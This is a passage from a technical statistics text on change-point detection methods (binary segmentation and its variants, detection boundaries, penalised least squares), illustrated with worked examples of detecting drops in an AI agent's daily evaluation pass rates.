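The theorem proves that binary segmentation is consistent if the spacing exceeds the order of T^(3/4). It does not prove that this condition is necessary, although the introduction to Fryzlewicz's paper describes the method as "only consistent when" it holds. The method may still give a correct answer when the condition fails, and often does for a single large jump close to one end of the record. The minimum spacing needed for any method to succeed is far smaller, of order log T for jumps of fixed size, according to the lower bound of Wang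 and colleagues.

Earlier theorems made stronger assumptions. Vostrikova's assumes that N is fixed. If the relative positions of the changes are fixed too, δ is a fixed share of T and no spacing exponent is needed. According to *Optimal Covariance Change Point Localization in High Dimensions* (Wang, Yu and Rinaldo, 2017), Venkatraman's theorem requires a spacing exponent above 7/8. It also assumes that the jumps do not shrink as the record gets longer. Lowering 7/8 to 3/4 would have been a considerable improvement.

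Doubts about the 3/4 came from a correction to a related paper. *Multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional time series via Sparsified Binary Segmentation* (Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2016) adapted the proof to panels of many series observed together, and also assumed an exponent above 3/4. In January 2015, before that paper appeared in print, Cho and Fryzlewicz issued *Corrections on "Multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional time series"* (2015), which replaced a lemma about how quickly the contrast falls on either side of a true change with a weaker one. The error bound for panels then becomes T^(5 − 5Θ) log² T, and the threshold exponent must lie between 5(1 − Θ)/2 and Θ − 1/2, which is possible only if Θ is above 6/7.

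The correction applies to panels, but the theorem for a single series relies on a similar lemma from a 2012 paper by Cho and Fryzlewicz. After corresponding with them, Lu and colleagues reported "strong reason to believe" that the 3/4 for a single series should also become 6/7, and assumed 6/7 in their own work to be safe.

Their remark doesn't include a counterexample, but one can be constructed. Suppose the expected score moves through the levels 0, κ, 0, −κ and 0, with each of the three middle stretches lasting δ batches and the pattern centred in the record. An agent would produce this pattern if its team rolled back a release that had raised its score, then later rolled back another that had lowered it.

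The running total D climbs to κδ at the end of the good spell, stays there for the δ normal batches that follow, and then falls. Over these δ batches, the noiseless contrast is almost constant, at about 2κδ/√T. It is highest at the two ends, where the real changes are, but exceeds its value in the middle by only about κδ³/T^(5/2). Over the same distance, noise changes the contrast by an amount of order σ√(δ/T).

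For jumps of fixed size, the noise is larger than the difference in height whenever δ grows more slowly than T^(4/5). The first split then lands at a nearly random place on the plateau, typically a sizeable fraction of δ from the nearest change. The contrast there exceeds any permitted threshold, so the algorithm accepts the split and never removes it. When δ grows as a power of T with an exponent between 3/4 and 4/5, this contradicts Theorem 3.1 as published.

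For example, suppose the agent runs 50 tasks a day for 100 days, so that σ is 7 points. Its pass rate is 58% except for ten days at 72% and then, after ten normal days in the middle of the record, ten days at 44%. The noiseless contrast is 28.1 points at either end of those normal days and 28.0 points halfway through them. Both values are above the default threshold of 21 points, so the algorithm will probably make a cut. But noise typically changes the contrast by about 3 points between the end of this stretch and its middle, so a difference of 0.1 points gives almost no guidance about where to cut.

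The lemma about the slope of the contrast fails here. According to the original proof, the contrast falls by at least order κ/√T for each batch the split moves away from the change. Just inside the plateau, it actually falls by only about 4κδ²/T^(5/2) per batch, which is smaller by a factor of order (δ/T)². The corrected lemma in Cho and Fryzlewicz allows for a fall this slow.

The same example also rules out exponents somewhat above 4/5. At these exponents, the first split lands near a real change but misses it by about σ²T⁴/(κ²δ⁴) batches, which leaves a leftover contrast of order σT²/δ². Unless δ grows faster than T^(5/6), this leftover is larger than the contrast in the first scan, which is of order κδ/√T. Any threshold low enough for the first split to pass then lets the leftover pass too, and the algorithm reports five changes instead of four.

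A guarantee that covers every arrangement of changes therefore cannot have an exponent below 5/6, and the corrected value of 6/7 is only slightly higher. For a record 100 times as long, changes must be about 52 times as far apart with an exponent of 6/7, but only about 32 times with 3/4. If the shortest stretch is a fixed share of the record, the correction makes little difference, because the slope of the contrast is then steep enough for the original argument to hold.

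## The detection boundary and how far binary segmentation falls short

The theorem for binary segmentation requires changes to be more than about T^(3/4) batches apart, and the true requirement is probably higher. This limit comes from the method. The data also impose a limit on any method, called the detection boundary. For shifts in the mean, this boundary is much lower, and statisticians have worked it out almost exactly.

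### When no method can succeed

The boundary depends on the ratio κ√δ/σ, where κ is the smallest jump, δ the smallest spacing and σ the noise. Wang and colleagues prove that no estimator is consistent when this ratio is below √log T. For any constant c below 1 and large enough T, every method has an expected localisation error of at least T/8 batches on at least one record whose ratio is about √(c log T).

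The proof uses records whose expected score is constant except in one batch, where it is σ√(c log T) higher. That batch lies in either the first or the last quarter of the record. A method that locates it even roughly must be able to tell which of the two quarters it is in.

To show that this is impossible, the proof compares such a record with a completely flat one. If the position of the odd batch were known, the likelihood ratio between the two would have mean 1 and variance T^c − 1 on flat data. But the position could be any of T/4 batches, so the relevant quantity is the average of T/4 likelihood ratios. These depend on different batches and are independent, which reduces the variance to

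4(T^c − 1)/T.

This tends to zero because c is below 1. The averaged ratio is then almost always close to 1, so a record with an odd batch early looks just like a flat record. By symmetry, a record with an odd batch near the end also looks just like a flat record, so no method can tell whether the odd batch came early or late.

Noise alone produces batches like this. For a year of daily batches, √log T is 2.4, and in a year with no change, about three days will fall at least 2.4σ below the average. With 350 tasks a day, a drop of 6.4 points for one day or 2.1 points for nine days gives the same ratio.

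For jumps of fixed size, the boundary requires the spacing to grow only as fast as log T. If a record grows from 365 to 36,500 batches, this spacing increases by a factor of 1.8, compared with 32 for T^(3/4) and 52 for T^(6/7). Wang and colleagues also prove that two practical methods succeed once the ratio is slightly above the order of √log T, so the lower bound can't be raised much. The lower bound is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee for every record of a given strength, but some of those records may still be easy.

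### How precisely a method can date a change

Even when a change is obvious, noise limits how precisely anyone can date it. Wang and colleagues compare two records that differ only in that the score falls d batches later in one of them. Only those d batches have different expected scores, so they contain all the evidence about which date is right. The strength of that evidence is proportional to dκ²/σ². Unless d is well above σ²/κ², any method will often choose the wrong date, so the localisation error is at least of order

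σ²/κ².

For a one-point fall in the coding agent's pass rate, this bound is about 49 days at 50 tasks a day, or seven days at 350. Both come to about 2,400 tasks, because σ² is p(1 − p)/m and so the bound in tasks is p(1 − p)/κ², whatever the batch size. For a five-point fall, it is about 100 tasks. These figures leave out a constant factor, so they show only the scale of the error.

The record length T does not appear in the bound, so a longer history does not date a change more precisely. The published error bound for binary segmentation is larger by a factor of (T/δ)² log T. That factor grows only as log T when the changes are a fixed share of the record apart, but it becomes very large when they are close together.

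### The energy of a single change

The ratio κ√δ/σ combines the smallest jump with the smallest spacing, even if they belong to different changes. One minor change can therefore push it below the boundary, and a consistency theorem then guarantees nothing about the other changes. Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization*, avoid this by giving each change its own measure of strength, called its energy:

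E = (jump/σ) × √(ab/(a + b)).

Here a and b are the numbers of batches in the flat stretches just before and just after the change. The energy is the noiseless CUSUM contrast, in units of σ, computed over the stretch between the two neighbouring changes.

Suppose that a year of 350-task batches contains a lasting eight-point fall after day 150 and a three-point dip on days 271 to 274. Almost any method would find the eight-point fall, because it has 150 flat days before it and 120 after it, which gives it an energy of 24.8. But κ√δ/σ is calculated from the smallest jump, three points, and the smallest spacing, four days. It is therefore only 2.3, just below √log T, and by that measure the whole record is hopeless.

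Verzelen and colleagues show that if a record contains at most one change, the energy needed to detect it is about √(2 log log T). This is much lower than √(2 log T) because neighbouring splits give nearly equal contrasts. For example, the contrasts after batch 100 and after batch 105 use nearly the same data. The contrast changes substantially only when the distance from the end of the record grows by some factor, such as two, so there are only about log T different comparisons in which noise could look like a change.

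They also show that the energy needed to detect a change depends on its position. With a test that adjusts for position, constant energy is enough for a change near the middle of the record or within a few batches of either end. The log log requirement applies to changes at intermediate distances, such as √T batches from an end.

For 365 batches, √(2 log log T) is 1.9. This is too low to use as a threshold, because an analyst who tests only one split, chosen in advance, already needs 1.96 for a 5% false alarm rate. The formula describes how the requirement grows in very long records. Verzelen and colleagues prove a version for records of finite length, which has extra terms for the error rates. For a 5% false alarm rate, that version applies only to energies above 5.7, which is probably far more than a team would need in practice.

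With two or more changes, the requirement rises because a temporary shift can be almost anywhere. A shift that lasts r batches has about T/r non-overlapping possible positions, each with different data, and noise alone will produce a contrast of about σ√(2 log(T/r)) in one of them. Verzelen and colleagues prove that if κ√r/σ is below √(2 log(T/r)) by a fixed proportion, and r is small compared with T, no test does much better than guessing. For a 14-day shift in a year of daily batches, this limit is about 2.6.

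They then replace consistency with a more realistic aim. A good method should find every change with high enough energy and report no spurious ones, placing at most one estimate in the region around each true change. They show that this is possible even if the record also contains any number of changes too small to detect. The method should then date each high-energy change with an error of order σ²/κ², where κ is the size of that change's jump.

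This suits AI evaluations, where small prompt edits and server updates may shift a score by amounts too small to detect. However, the flat stretches are defined to end at the nearest true change of any size. A tiny change three days after a large one therefore sharply lowers the large change's calculated energy, even though the large change remains almost as easy to detect.

### Why the constant matters

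In many statistical problems, a method counts as optimal if its requirements grow at the right rate. Yu adopts this convention and ignores logarithmic factors. Jang and Walther (2024) argue in *Fast and Optimal Changepoint Detection and Localization using Bonferroni Triplets* that this convention is too loose for detecting changes, where even the constant in front of √log T matters.

Davis and Walther (2026), in *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection*, illustrate this with a detection threshold of √(2 log T). Using √(3 log T) instead may look harmless, but

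√(3 log T) = √(2 log T^1.5),

so it is equivalent to having T^1.5 observations to search through. For a year of daily batches, T^1.5 is 6,973, or about 19 years of daily testing.

The practical difference is smaller than this suggests. The threshold is 22% higher, so a team would need a jump 22% larger or 50% more tasks per batch. But proofs often use much larger constants. Fryzlewicz bounds the noise on every stretch by σ√(8 log T), which is what σ√(2 log T) would become for a record of T⁴ batches. A jump would need four times as many tasks per batch to exceed this bound as to exceed σ√(2 log T).

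Jang and Walther find the exact constant. Let ℓ be the shorter of the two flat stretches beside a change. A method can reliably detect the change if its energy is slightly above √(2 log(T/ℓ)), provided that the neighbouring changes are close compared with T. Slightly below that level, no test can do so in general. They also show how to add a change just below the limit to almost any record, not just a flat one, so that no test would reliably detect it.

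Finding all of m changes at once requires an energy of about

√(2 log(T/ℓ)) + √(2 log m).

The T/ℓ term protects against false detections, while the m term ensures that noise hides none of the m changes. If the changes are evenly spaced, m is about T/ℓ and the requirement doubles. For example, a team that wanted to find all 25 changes spaced two weeks apart in one year would need each to have an energy of about 5.1, compared with 2.6 to find one of them.

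### Tolerating a share of false detections

Accepting some errors can lower the requirement. Most procedures limit the probability of reporting even one false change. Davis and Walther instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Their procedure reports intervals that are likely to contain a change.

1. It takes a fixed collection of intervals of many lengths, each with a candidate split inside it, and computes a p-value for each from the data in that interval alone.
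2. It treats two tests as dependent if their intervals overlap, since they then share data.
3. It reports an interval if it belongs to some set of non-overlapping intervals whose p-values are all at most αS/M, where S is the number of intervals in the set, M is the total number of tests and α is the chosen error rate.

To be reported, an interval with no support from others must have a p-value below α/M, as with an ordinary correction for multiple tests. If ten non-overlapping intervals all show signs of a change, the limit for each rises to 10α/M. If the batches are independent and the p-values are valid, the false discovery rate is at most α for a record of any length. With α at 10% and 100 non-overlapping intervals reported, a team should expect about ten or fewer to contain no change.

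The number of detectable changes replaces ℓ in the energy requirement, so the procedure can detect weaker changes than Jang and Walther's only when that number exceeds ℓ. If the changes are evenly spaced, there must be more than about √T of them, or at least 20 in a year of daily batches. A team that expects three or four regressions a year would gain nothing, but a team analysing a long deployment log with many changes might.

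The simulations are consistent with this. With 127 changes in 256 observations, the procedure found more of them than Jang and Walther's did. An older false discovery rate method, FDRSeg, often found even more changes but located them less precisely. When the noise was heavy-tailed enough to have no finite variance, FDRSeg's false discovery rate exceeded 50%, against a target of 10%.

Davis and Walther prove that their threshold has the best possible constant only when the number of changes and their spacing both grow more slowly than any power of T. In that case the threshold is √(2 log T) to leading order, which is no lower than under ordinary error control. Their guarantee also fails if the noise is correlated between batches or its variance changes.

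### A 14-day drop in a year of daily scores

Wang and colleagues call binary segmentation "consistent yet not optimal", while Jang and Walther, like Verzelen and colleagues, call it inconsistent. They differ mostly because they have different records in mind. The method is consistent if changes are far enough apart, but it can fail on records well above the detection boundary.

To see how large the gap can be, suppose a team runs 350 tasks a day for 365 days. The agent's pass rate is 58%, except that after day 182 it drops by κ for 14 days and then recovers. The noise and the default threshold are

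σ = √(0.58 × 0.42/350) = 2.64 points,

ζ = σ√(2 log 365) = 9.06 points.

In the first scan, which covers the whole year, the noiseless contrast is largest at the start of the drop. The average from then on is only 14κ/183 lower than before, so the contrast is

√(182 × 183/365) × 14κ/183 = 0.731κ,

and it reaches the threshold when κ is 9.06/0.731, or 12.4 points. If the analyst scans only the 14 days before the drop and the 14 days during it, the contrast becomes

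√(14 × 14/28) × κ = 2.65κ,

which reaches the threshold at 3.4 points. To detect a 3.4-point drop equally well by scanning the whole year, the team would have to run about 4,600 tasks a day instead of 350.

A drop of exactly this size has only about an even chance of exceeding the threshold at that split, since noise is as likely to lower the contrast as to raise it. For a 90% chance, the drop must be about 17 points in the whole-year scan and 4.7 points in the 28-day scan.

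A better threshold can't close the gap between the two scans. An analyst who doesn't know when the drop happened has to search many short intervals, which gives noise more chances to cross the threshold, so that scan arguably needs a higher one. But even with the cautious σ√(8 log T), the 28-day interval needs a drop of only 6.9 points. Testing the whole year at a single known date, with a threshold of 1.96σ, would still need a drop of 7.1 points.

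| Change | Days scanned | Noiseless contrast | Drop needed to reach 9.06 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day drop | all 365 | 0.73κ | 12.4 points |
| 14-day drop | 14 before, 14 during | 2.65κ | 3.4 points |
| 14-day drop | all 182 before, 14 during | 3.61κ | 2.5 points |
| Lasting drop after day 182 | all 365 | 9.55κ | 0.95 points |

The stretch with all 182 earlier days defines the energy of the first change. Jang and Walther's limit for that change is an energy of about 2.6, which corresponds to a drop of 1.9 points. The limit applies to long records, so a team shouldn't expect to reach it with one year of data, but it suggests that a 28-day scan is within a factor of two of the best possible result.

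### A single lasting change

Binary segmentation does not have this problem when the change is lasting. If the score falls once and stays down, the stretch between the neighbouring changes is the whole record. The first scan covers all of it, so the contrast equals the full energy. This scan is also the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for one change at an unknown date, which Verzelen and colleagues note can reach the optimal √(2 log log T) with a suitable threshold.

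In very long records the default threshold is higher than that, but the loss is small for a year of daily batches. A lasting drop halfway through the year reaches the threshold at 0.95 points. Even an analyst who knew the date in advance, and could use a threshold of 1.96σ, would need a drop of 0.54 points. The estimated date is also about as accurate as possible. For a single, clearly detectable change well inside the record, its error is of order σ²/κ².

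The 14-day drop was also a single change until the agent recovered. If the team had run binary segmentation on day 196, the last day of the drop, the scan would have covered 182 normal days and 14 bad ones. A drop of about 2.4 points would then have reached the threshold, which is slightly lower for a shorter record.

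## Variants that search shorter intervals

A scan of the whole year hides a 14-day drop that a scan of the right 28 days shows clearly, but a team that doesn't know about the drop can't know which 28 days to scan. Several methods therefore search many stretches of the record. They differ in which stretches they search and how they choose among the splits they find.

### Wild binary segmentation

Wild binary segmentation, which Fryzlewicz introduced in 2014, picks the stretches at random. The analyst proceeds as follows.

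1. Draw M intervals, choosing both ends of each one at random from the T batches.
2. On each interval, compute the CUSUM contrast at every split, using only the batches inside the interval.
3. Find the split with the largest contrast over all the intervals.
4. If that contrast exceeds the threshold ζ, record a change there and cut the record in two.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on each part, using only the intervals that lie wholly inside it, and stop when no contrast exceeds ζ.

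Step 5 discards every interval that crosses an accepted split. Without this step, the analyst would report one change several times, because many intervals contain the same change and noise shifts its apparent date slightly between them. Fryzlewicz also suggests adding the whole current stretch to the list at each stage, because it is the best interval to search when it contains a single lasting change. With that addition and M = 0, the method is plain binary segmentation.

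Fryzlewicz's Theorem 3.2 makes the same assumptions about the noise as the theorem for the plain method, but it allows much weaker changes. It requires κ√δ/σ to be at least a large enough multiple of √log T, which is the order of the detection boundary. The threshold must lie between a multiple of σ√log T and a multiple of κ√δ. The method then finds exactly N changes and places each within C(σ²/κ²) log T batches of the truth, with probability at least

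1 − C₁/T − (T/δ)(1 − δ²/(9T²))^M.

The last term allows for unlucky draws. An interval suits a particular change if it starts in a window of δ/3 batches a little before the change and ends in a window of the same length a little after it. It then contains no other change and has enough data on both sides. Both ends land in the right windows with probability (δ/(3T))², and there are at most about T/δ changes to cover. The term falls below 1/T if

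M ≥ 9(T/δ)² log(T²/δ).

If the distance between changes is a fixed share of the record's length, M only needs to grow in proportion to log T. For a year of daily batches with changes 14 days apart, the formula gives about 56,000 intervals. Fryzlewicz recommends 5,000 for records of up to a few thousand observations. With 5,000 draws, there is a 44% chance that no interval is placed around a given change as the theorem requires. Less well-placed intervals can still reveal the change, so 5,000 intervals are often enough, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

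### The dispute over optimality

Wang and colleagues found "critical errors" in the proof of this theorem. According to *Seeded Binary Segmentation*, by Kovács and colleagues, one error was that the proof applied some bounds for intervals with one change to intervals with several. The paper also says that the method itself is flawed, because always taking the highest contrast, which it calls greedy selection, does not lead to optimal detection.

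Wang and colleagues recover a nearly optimal guarantee by adding the condition that no interval is longer than a fixed multiple of δ, the smallest spacing between changes. The analyst would have to know δ before looking for the changes. Yu, a co-author, later called this condition "of course not practical" but essential to the result.

Without a cap, intervals can be as long as the record. Yu calculates that the required κ√δ/σ then rises by a factor of T/δ, and the bound on the localisation error rises by a factor of (T/δ)², which gives it the same form as the published bound for plain binary segmentation. For changes 14 days apart in a one-year record, the two factors are 26 and 680. For jumps of fixed size, the spacing has to exceed roughly T^(2/3), which is smaller than the T^(3/4) or T^(6/7) of the plain method but much larger than the log T that Fryzlewicz claimed.

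An example shows that the factor T/δ reflects a real weakness. Suppose an agent runs 350 tasks a day, and its pass rate is 58% for 176 days, 52% for the next 14 and 46% for the last 175. Over the whole year, the noiseless contrast is 110.3 points at both changes. Halfway between them, on day 183, it is only 0.08 points lower, and noise typically alters that difference by about 0.7 points. The highest contrast can therefore fall almost anywhere in those 14 days.

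Searching shorter intervals doesn't help here, because wild binary segmentation chooses the interval with the largest contrast, which tends to be a long one. The best interval that contains only the first change has a contrast of 21.6 points, far below the 110 points for the full series. If the method cuts at day 183, each part still contains a real change seven days from the cut, with a contrast of 15.6 points. That exceeds the default threshold of 9.06, so the method reports three changes instead of two, as plain binary segmentation does.

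In general, the contrast midway between two such steps is lower than at the steps by about κδ²/T^(3/2), and noise changes this difference by about σ√(δ/T). The real changes can be distinguished from the midpoint only if κ√δ/σ is larger than about T/δ, which is again Yu's factor.

A team could guess a cap, but a low one makes small, lasting drops harder to detect. If no interval may exceed 28 days, a lasting drop halfway through the year has to be 3.4 points to reach the default threshold, instead of 0.95. A cap therefore suits a team that expects short, sharp incidents more than one that worries about small, permanent losses.

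### Choosing the narrowest interval

Another remedy keeps the random intervals but changes how the analyst chooses among them. Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Change-point Detection*, first discard every interval whose largest contrast is below ζ. From the rest they take the shortest interval, whatever its contrast, and record a change at its best split. They then repeat the search on each side of that change.

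The shortest interval is safer because it has little room for a second change. In the example above, an interval centred on one of the six-point drops reaches the threshold once it is ten days long, while an interval containing both drops must be at least 16 days long. The shortest interval that reaches the threshold will therefore almost certainly contain only one change, and the highest contrast there gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the change's date.

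Baranowski and colleagues prove that this method works at a signal strength of order √log T and places each change within order (σ²/κ²) log T batches, without capping interval length. Their proof requires four times as many random intervals as Fryzlewicz's formula does, or about 224,000 for changes 14 days apart in a year. But a year of daily batches has only 365 × 364/2 = 66,430 intervals of two days or more, so an analyst could search all of them instead.

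In practice, the narrowest rule can give unstable results. Raising the threshold can change which interval it selects first, which alters every later step, whereas with greedy selection it only removes changes from the end of a ranked list. *Seeded Binary Segmentation* notes that two similar thresholds can give different numbers of changes at different dates, and that a higher threshold can even give more changes. Yu also calls the rule too sensitive to its settings in numerical experiments.

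Isolating one change at a time also helps with changes of slope, where the best-fitting single bend can fall midway between two real ones. In an example from Baranowski and colleagues, the real bends are at observations 350 and 650, and the best single fit puts one at 500. Wild binary segmentation can make this error on any interval that contains both bends, while the narrowest rule tends to avoid such intervals. Look-ahead binary segmentation, a newer method by Fryzlewicz, addresses the same problem.

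The narrowest rule also appears in work on language models. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) looks for where watermarked output begins and ends in a text. It describes the rule as a way to avoid segments with two or more change points, which are likely when someone has pasted several generated passages into one document.

### Seeded intervals

About 85% of intervals drawn at random from a 365-day record last more than 28 days, so few are useful for finding a two-week incident. *Seeded Binary Segmentation* replaces the random intervals with a fixed set that has many short intervals and few long ones.

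The simplest version of the set starts with the whole record. The next layer has three intervals of half that length, covering the first, middle and last halves of the record. The layer after that has seven intervals, each a quarter of the record's length, the next has fifteen, each an eighth, and so on down to the shortest intervals. In each layer, neighbouring intervals overlap by at least half their length.

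Because of this overlap, nearly every change lies in the middle half of some interval in each layer. Even a change a quarter of the way from one end has a contrast only 13% lower than it would have in the centre. The recommended version adds a layer between each pair of adjacent layers, so interval lengths shrink by a factor of √2 instead of 2, and some interval is more likely to match the spacing of the changes well.

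If the interval lengths shrink by a factor of 1/a from layer to layer, the intervals contain at most 6T⌈log T/log(1/a)⌉ batches in total, counting a batch once for each interval that contains it. Computing all their contrasts therefore takes time of order T log T, however many changes there are, whereas plain binary segmentation takes time of order T² in the worst case.

The analyst can select changes from seeded intervals with either the greedy or the narrowest rule. *Seeded Binary Segmentation* proves consistency for the narrowest rule, with the same rates that Baranowski and colleagues obtained. It has no such proof for the greedy rule, because a long interval with several changes can still have the highest contrast even when the intervals are fixed.

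Analysts can also replace the CUSUM contrast with another test for a single change. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025), a study of remote-sensing images, combines seeded intervals with four tests.

### Fitting all the changes at once

Penalised least squares avoids choosing intervals altogether. It compares every possible set of change points and picks the one that minimises

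(sum of squared residuals) + λ × (number of changes),

where each flat stretch has its own mean and λ is the penalty for one more change. As with the Schwarz criterion, each penalty matches a threshold, here √λ, so the default threshold corresponds to λ = 2σ² log T.

Unlike binary segmentation, joint fitting evaluates all the changes together, so it can exclude a cut that looked good by itself. In the example with the two six-point drops, a fit with changes after days 176 and 190 is already exact apart from noise. Adding a change after day 183 would barely improve the fit and would increase the penalty by λ.

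For the 14-day drop that recovers, the two changes together lower the sum of squares by 13.5κ². With the penalty above, they are worth including if the drop is larger than about 3.5 points, compared with 12.4 points for plain binary segmentation.

There are 2^(T − 1) possible sets of changes, but dynamic programming finds the best without listing them. Let F(t) be the lowest cost for the first t batches. The last flat stretch must start somewhere, so

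F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + RSS(s + 1, t) + λ],

where RSS(s + 1, t) is the sum of squared residuals when one mean fits batches s + 1 to t. Setting F(0) = −λ means that the first stretch costs nothing extra. The analyst works forward from t = 1 to t = T, storing the best s each time, and then traces the changes back from the end. This takes on the order of T² operations.

Wang and colleagues prove that this method is consistent if κ√δ/σ grows slightly faster than √log T and λ is a large enough multiple of σ² log T. The localisation error of each change is at most of order σ² log T divided by the square of its jump, so a small change elsewhere in the record doesn't make a large one harder to date. The theorem doesn't require random intervals or a cap. Yu prefers the method because it has one setting to choose instead of two and its worst-case running time is of order T² instead of T³.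 The team still has to choose λ, and the theorem doesn't specify which multiple of σ² log T is large enough.

### What simulations show

Fryzlewicz's 2014 paper compares these approaches on 100 simulated records of each of five artificial signals. The blocks, fms and mix signals have irregular jumps and spacing. The teeth10 signal alternates between two levels every ten observations, and stairs10 climbs one step every ten. The table gives the number of records in which each method found the right number of changes.

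| Method | blocks | fms | mix | teeth10 | stairs10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain binary segmentation, default threshold | 39 | 49 | 19 | 14 | 79 |
| Wild, default threshold | 38 | 32 | 32 | 77 | 63 |
| Wild, threshold 30% higher | 8 | 92 | 12 | 38 | 87 |
| Wild, strengthened Schwarz criterion | 46 | 95 | 33 | 80 | 61 |
| Penalised least squares (Segmentor3IsBack) | 51 | 89 | 14 | 47 | 0 |
| Penalised least squares (PELT) | 8 | 15 | 11 | 38 | 34 |

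Wild binary segmentation has its clearest advantage on teeth10, where the jumps cancel. Plain binary segmentation does better on stairs10, where the jumps accumulate, at the default threshold. The threshold matters about as much as the method: raising it by 30% increases the wild version's result from 32 to 92 on fms but reduces it from 77 to 38 on teeth10.

The software tools Segmentor3IsBack and PELT both minimise a penalised sum of squares exactly, so the large gaps between their results must come mostly from how each sets the penalty, not from the search. PELT tended to report too many changes on every signal, and a larger penalty would have removed some of them. The table is therefore weak evidence against penalised least squares itself.

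*Seeded Binary Segmentation* repeats the experiment with both selection rules. On stairs10, greedy selection overestimated the number of changes by about 0.45 on average with either kind of interval, while the narrowest rule overestimated it by 0.10 to 0.14. The example with two successive drops would lead one to expect this error. On teeth10, greedy selection was slightly better, with an average worst localisation error of 7 to 8 observations, compared with 9 to 11 for the narrowest rule. The paper also reports that more noise tends to favour greedy selection, so neither rule is always the better choice.

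In the same experiment, seeded intervals lost a little accuracy on the longest signal, blocks. The average worst error was 43 observations, compared with 32 for 5,000 random intervals. A denser set of seeded intervals reduced it to 33 while still searching about a tenth as much data as the random intervals.

Very frequent changes are a harder test. In *Detecting possibly frequent change-points*, Fryzlewicz (2018) simulated 1,000 observations that switch between 0 and 1 every five observations, with σ = 0.3. Most of the 15 existing methods tested found at most a small share of the 199 changes. In one record, wild binary segmentation with 5,000 intervals could propose only 119 candidates, so no stopping rule could have recovered the rest of the changes.

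Penalties can also fail here because they nearly cancel the improvement in fit. Fitting all 199 changes lowers the noiseless sum of squares by 250, or about 2,780σ², but a penalty of 2σ² log T per change adds up to about 2,750σ². Fryzlewicz's replacement, wild binary segmentation 2, draws about 100 new intervals on every part after each cut, so it never runs out of candidates. It then uses the steepest drop in the ranked contrasts instead of a penalty. It did much better on this signal, though *Seeded Binary Segmentation* points out that its selection rule is also greedy and so not optimal in theory. A log cut into short time slots might look like this signal, though few teams are likely to change an agent every five days for years.

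### When speed matters

For daily evaluations, even the most thorough search takes little computing time. Searching all 66,430 intervals in a year means computing about 8.1 million contrasts. Fryzlewicz's 2014 program took 1.2 seconds to search 5,000 random intervals on 2,000 observations, which is about 3.3 million contrasts, so the full search would have taken about three seconds even then. Searching every interval also removes the randomness, which is useful if an auditor wants to reproduce the result exactly. Penalised least squares needs even less computation because it evaluates only about 67,000 stretches.

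Speed matters more when the team sets its threshold by simulation, because every simulated flat record must go through the same full search. At three seconds each, 10,000 records would take over eight hours. The recommended seeded intervals need only about 13,000 contrasts per record, which would cut the total time to about a minute.

The choice between seeded and random intervals also matters when each comparison takes a lot of computation. *Seeded Binary Segmentation* reports an experiment that looked for changes in the relationships among 20 variables, which meant fitting a statistical model on both sides of every split. Seeded intervals took about 28 seconds to reach an accuracy that took random intervals about 2,300 seconds.

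Random intervals are very slow to search in long deployment logs. *Intelligent sampling for multiple change-points in exceedingly long time series* (2017) gives the running time of wild binary segmentation as order (T³/δ²) log(T²/δ), compared with T log T for the plain method. For a month of one-second slots with changes at least an hour apart, Fryzlewicz's formula gives about 100 million random intervals. At the 2014 speed, searching them would take about a year, while searching seeded intervals would take at most about four minutes.

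Other methods save time by skipping some slots. *Intelligent sampling for multiple change-points in exceedingly long time series* first searches a thinned-out version of the log, then examines the full data only near the changes it found. The first search can miss a short incident.

*Optimistic search* (2020) instead saves time by checking fewer splits. It compares the contrast at two candidate splits, discards the part of the stretch beyond the split with the lower contrast, and repeats until only a few splits remain. On 2.6 million slots, this takes a few dozen contrasts rather than 2.6 million. It works well for a single change, but Yu notes that when there are several changes, they must be further apart than the best methods require.

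A simpler option for a team that only cares about shifts lasting many hours is to add up the log by the hour before searching. A month then has 720 batches, and even searching every interval would take less than half a minute.

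## Noise in evaluation scores: counts, rare failures and dependence

The calculations so far assume that the noise in a batch score is Gaussian, equally large in every batch and independent between batches. Real scores come from counting passes and failures, often on shared servers, so none of these assumptions is exactly true. The Gaussian assumption causes little error unless failures are rare, and unequal noise is easy to correct for. Correlation between batches is harder to correct for because it can look just like a change in the system's behaviour.

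### Pass rates as counts

A pass rate lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far noise can move it. If the m items in a batch pass or fail independently, then by Hoeffding's inequality the score lands more than x from its expected value with probability at most 2 exp(−2mx²). This holds even if some items are harder than others. The noise is therefore sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, with σ² at most 1/(4m).

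Yu states the consistency theorem for penalised least squares under independent sub-Gaussian noise, so it covers pass rates. Yu also assumes that scores vary continuously, but only to rule out ties between splits. With pass rates, an analyst can break a tie by taking the earlier split.

The same inequality gives a false alarm bound that doesn't rely on a Gaussian approximation. In a flat record, the contrast exceeds ζ somewhere in a single scan with probability at most 2(T − 1) exp(−2mζ²). For 100 batches of 50 tasks, the bound is 5% at a threshold of 29 points, whereas the default threshold is 21 points.

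The variance 1/(4m) is accurate for pass rates near 50% but much too high near 0% or 100%. With 50 tasks, it gives a standard deviation of 7.1 points, while the true standard deviation at a 98% pass rate is 2.0 points. Because the noise changes with the pass rate, a threshold that suits one stretch of the record may be far too high for another.

Noise also depends on batch size, which varies a lot in deployment logs. Suppose a stretch has five hours with 1,000 requests each and five with 20. Averaging the ten hourly rates gives a result with 3.6 times the standard deviation of the overall rate, because the quiet hours count as much as the busy ones. The weighted contrast avoids this:

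C_w = √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) × |r₁ − r₂|.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items before and after the split, and r₁ and r₂ are the pass rates over those items. In a flat record with independent items, C_w has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) at every split. The analyst divides C_w by this standard deviation, using the pass rate of the stretch for p, and compares the result with √(2 log T). If all batches are the same size, the result equals the ordinary C/σ. Without noise, the weighted contrast also peaks at a real change, because it equals the ordinary contrast on the individual items, with splits allowed only between batches.

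A binomial likelihood ratio uses the exact distribution of the counts:

Λ = 2n₁ KL(r₁, r) + 2n₂ KL(r₂, r), where

KL(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

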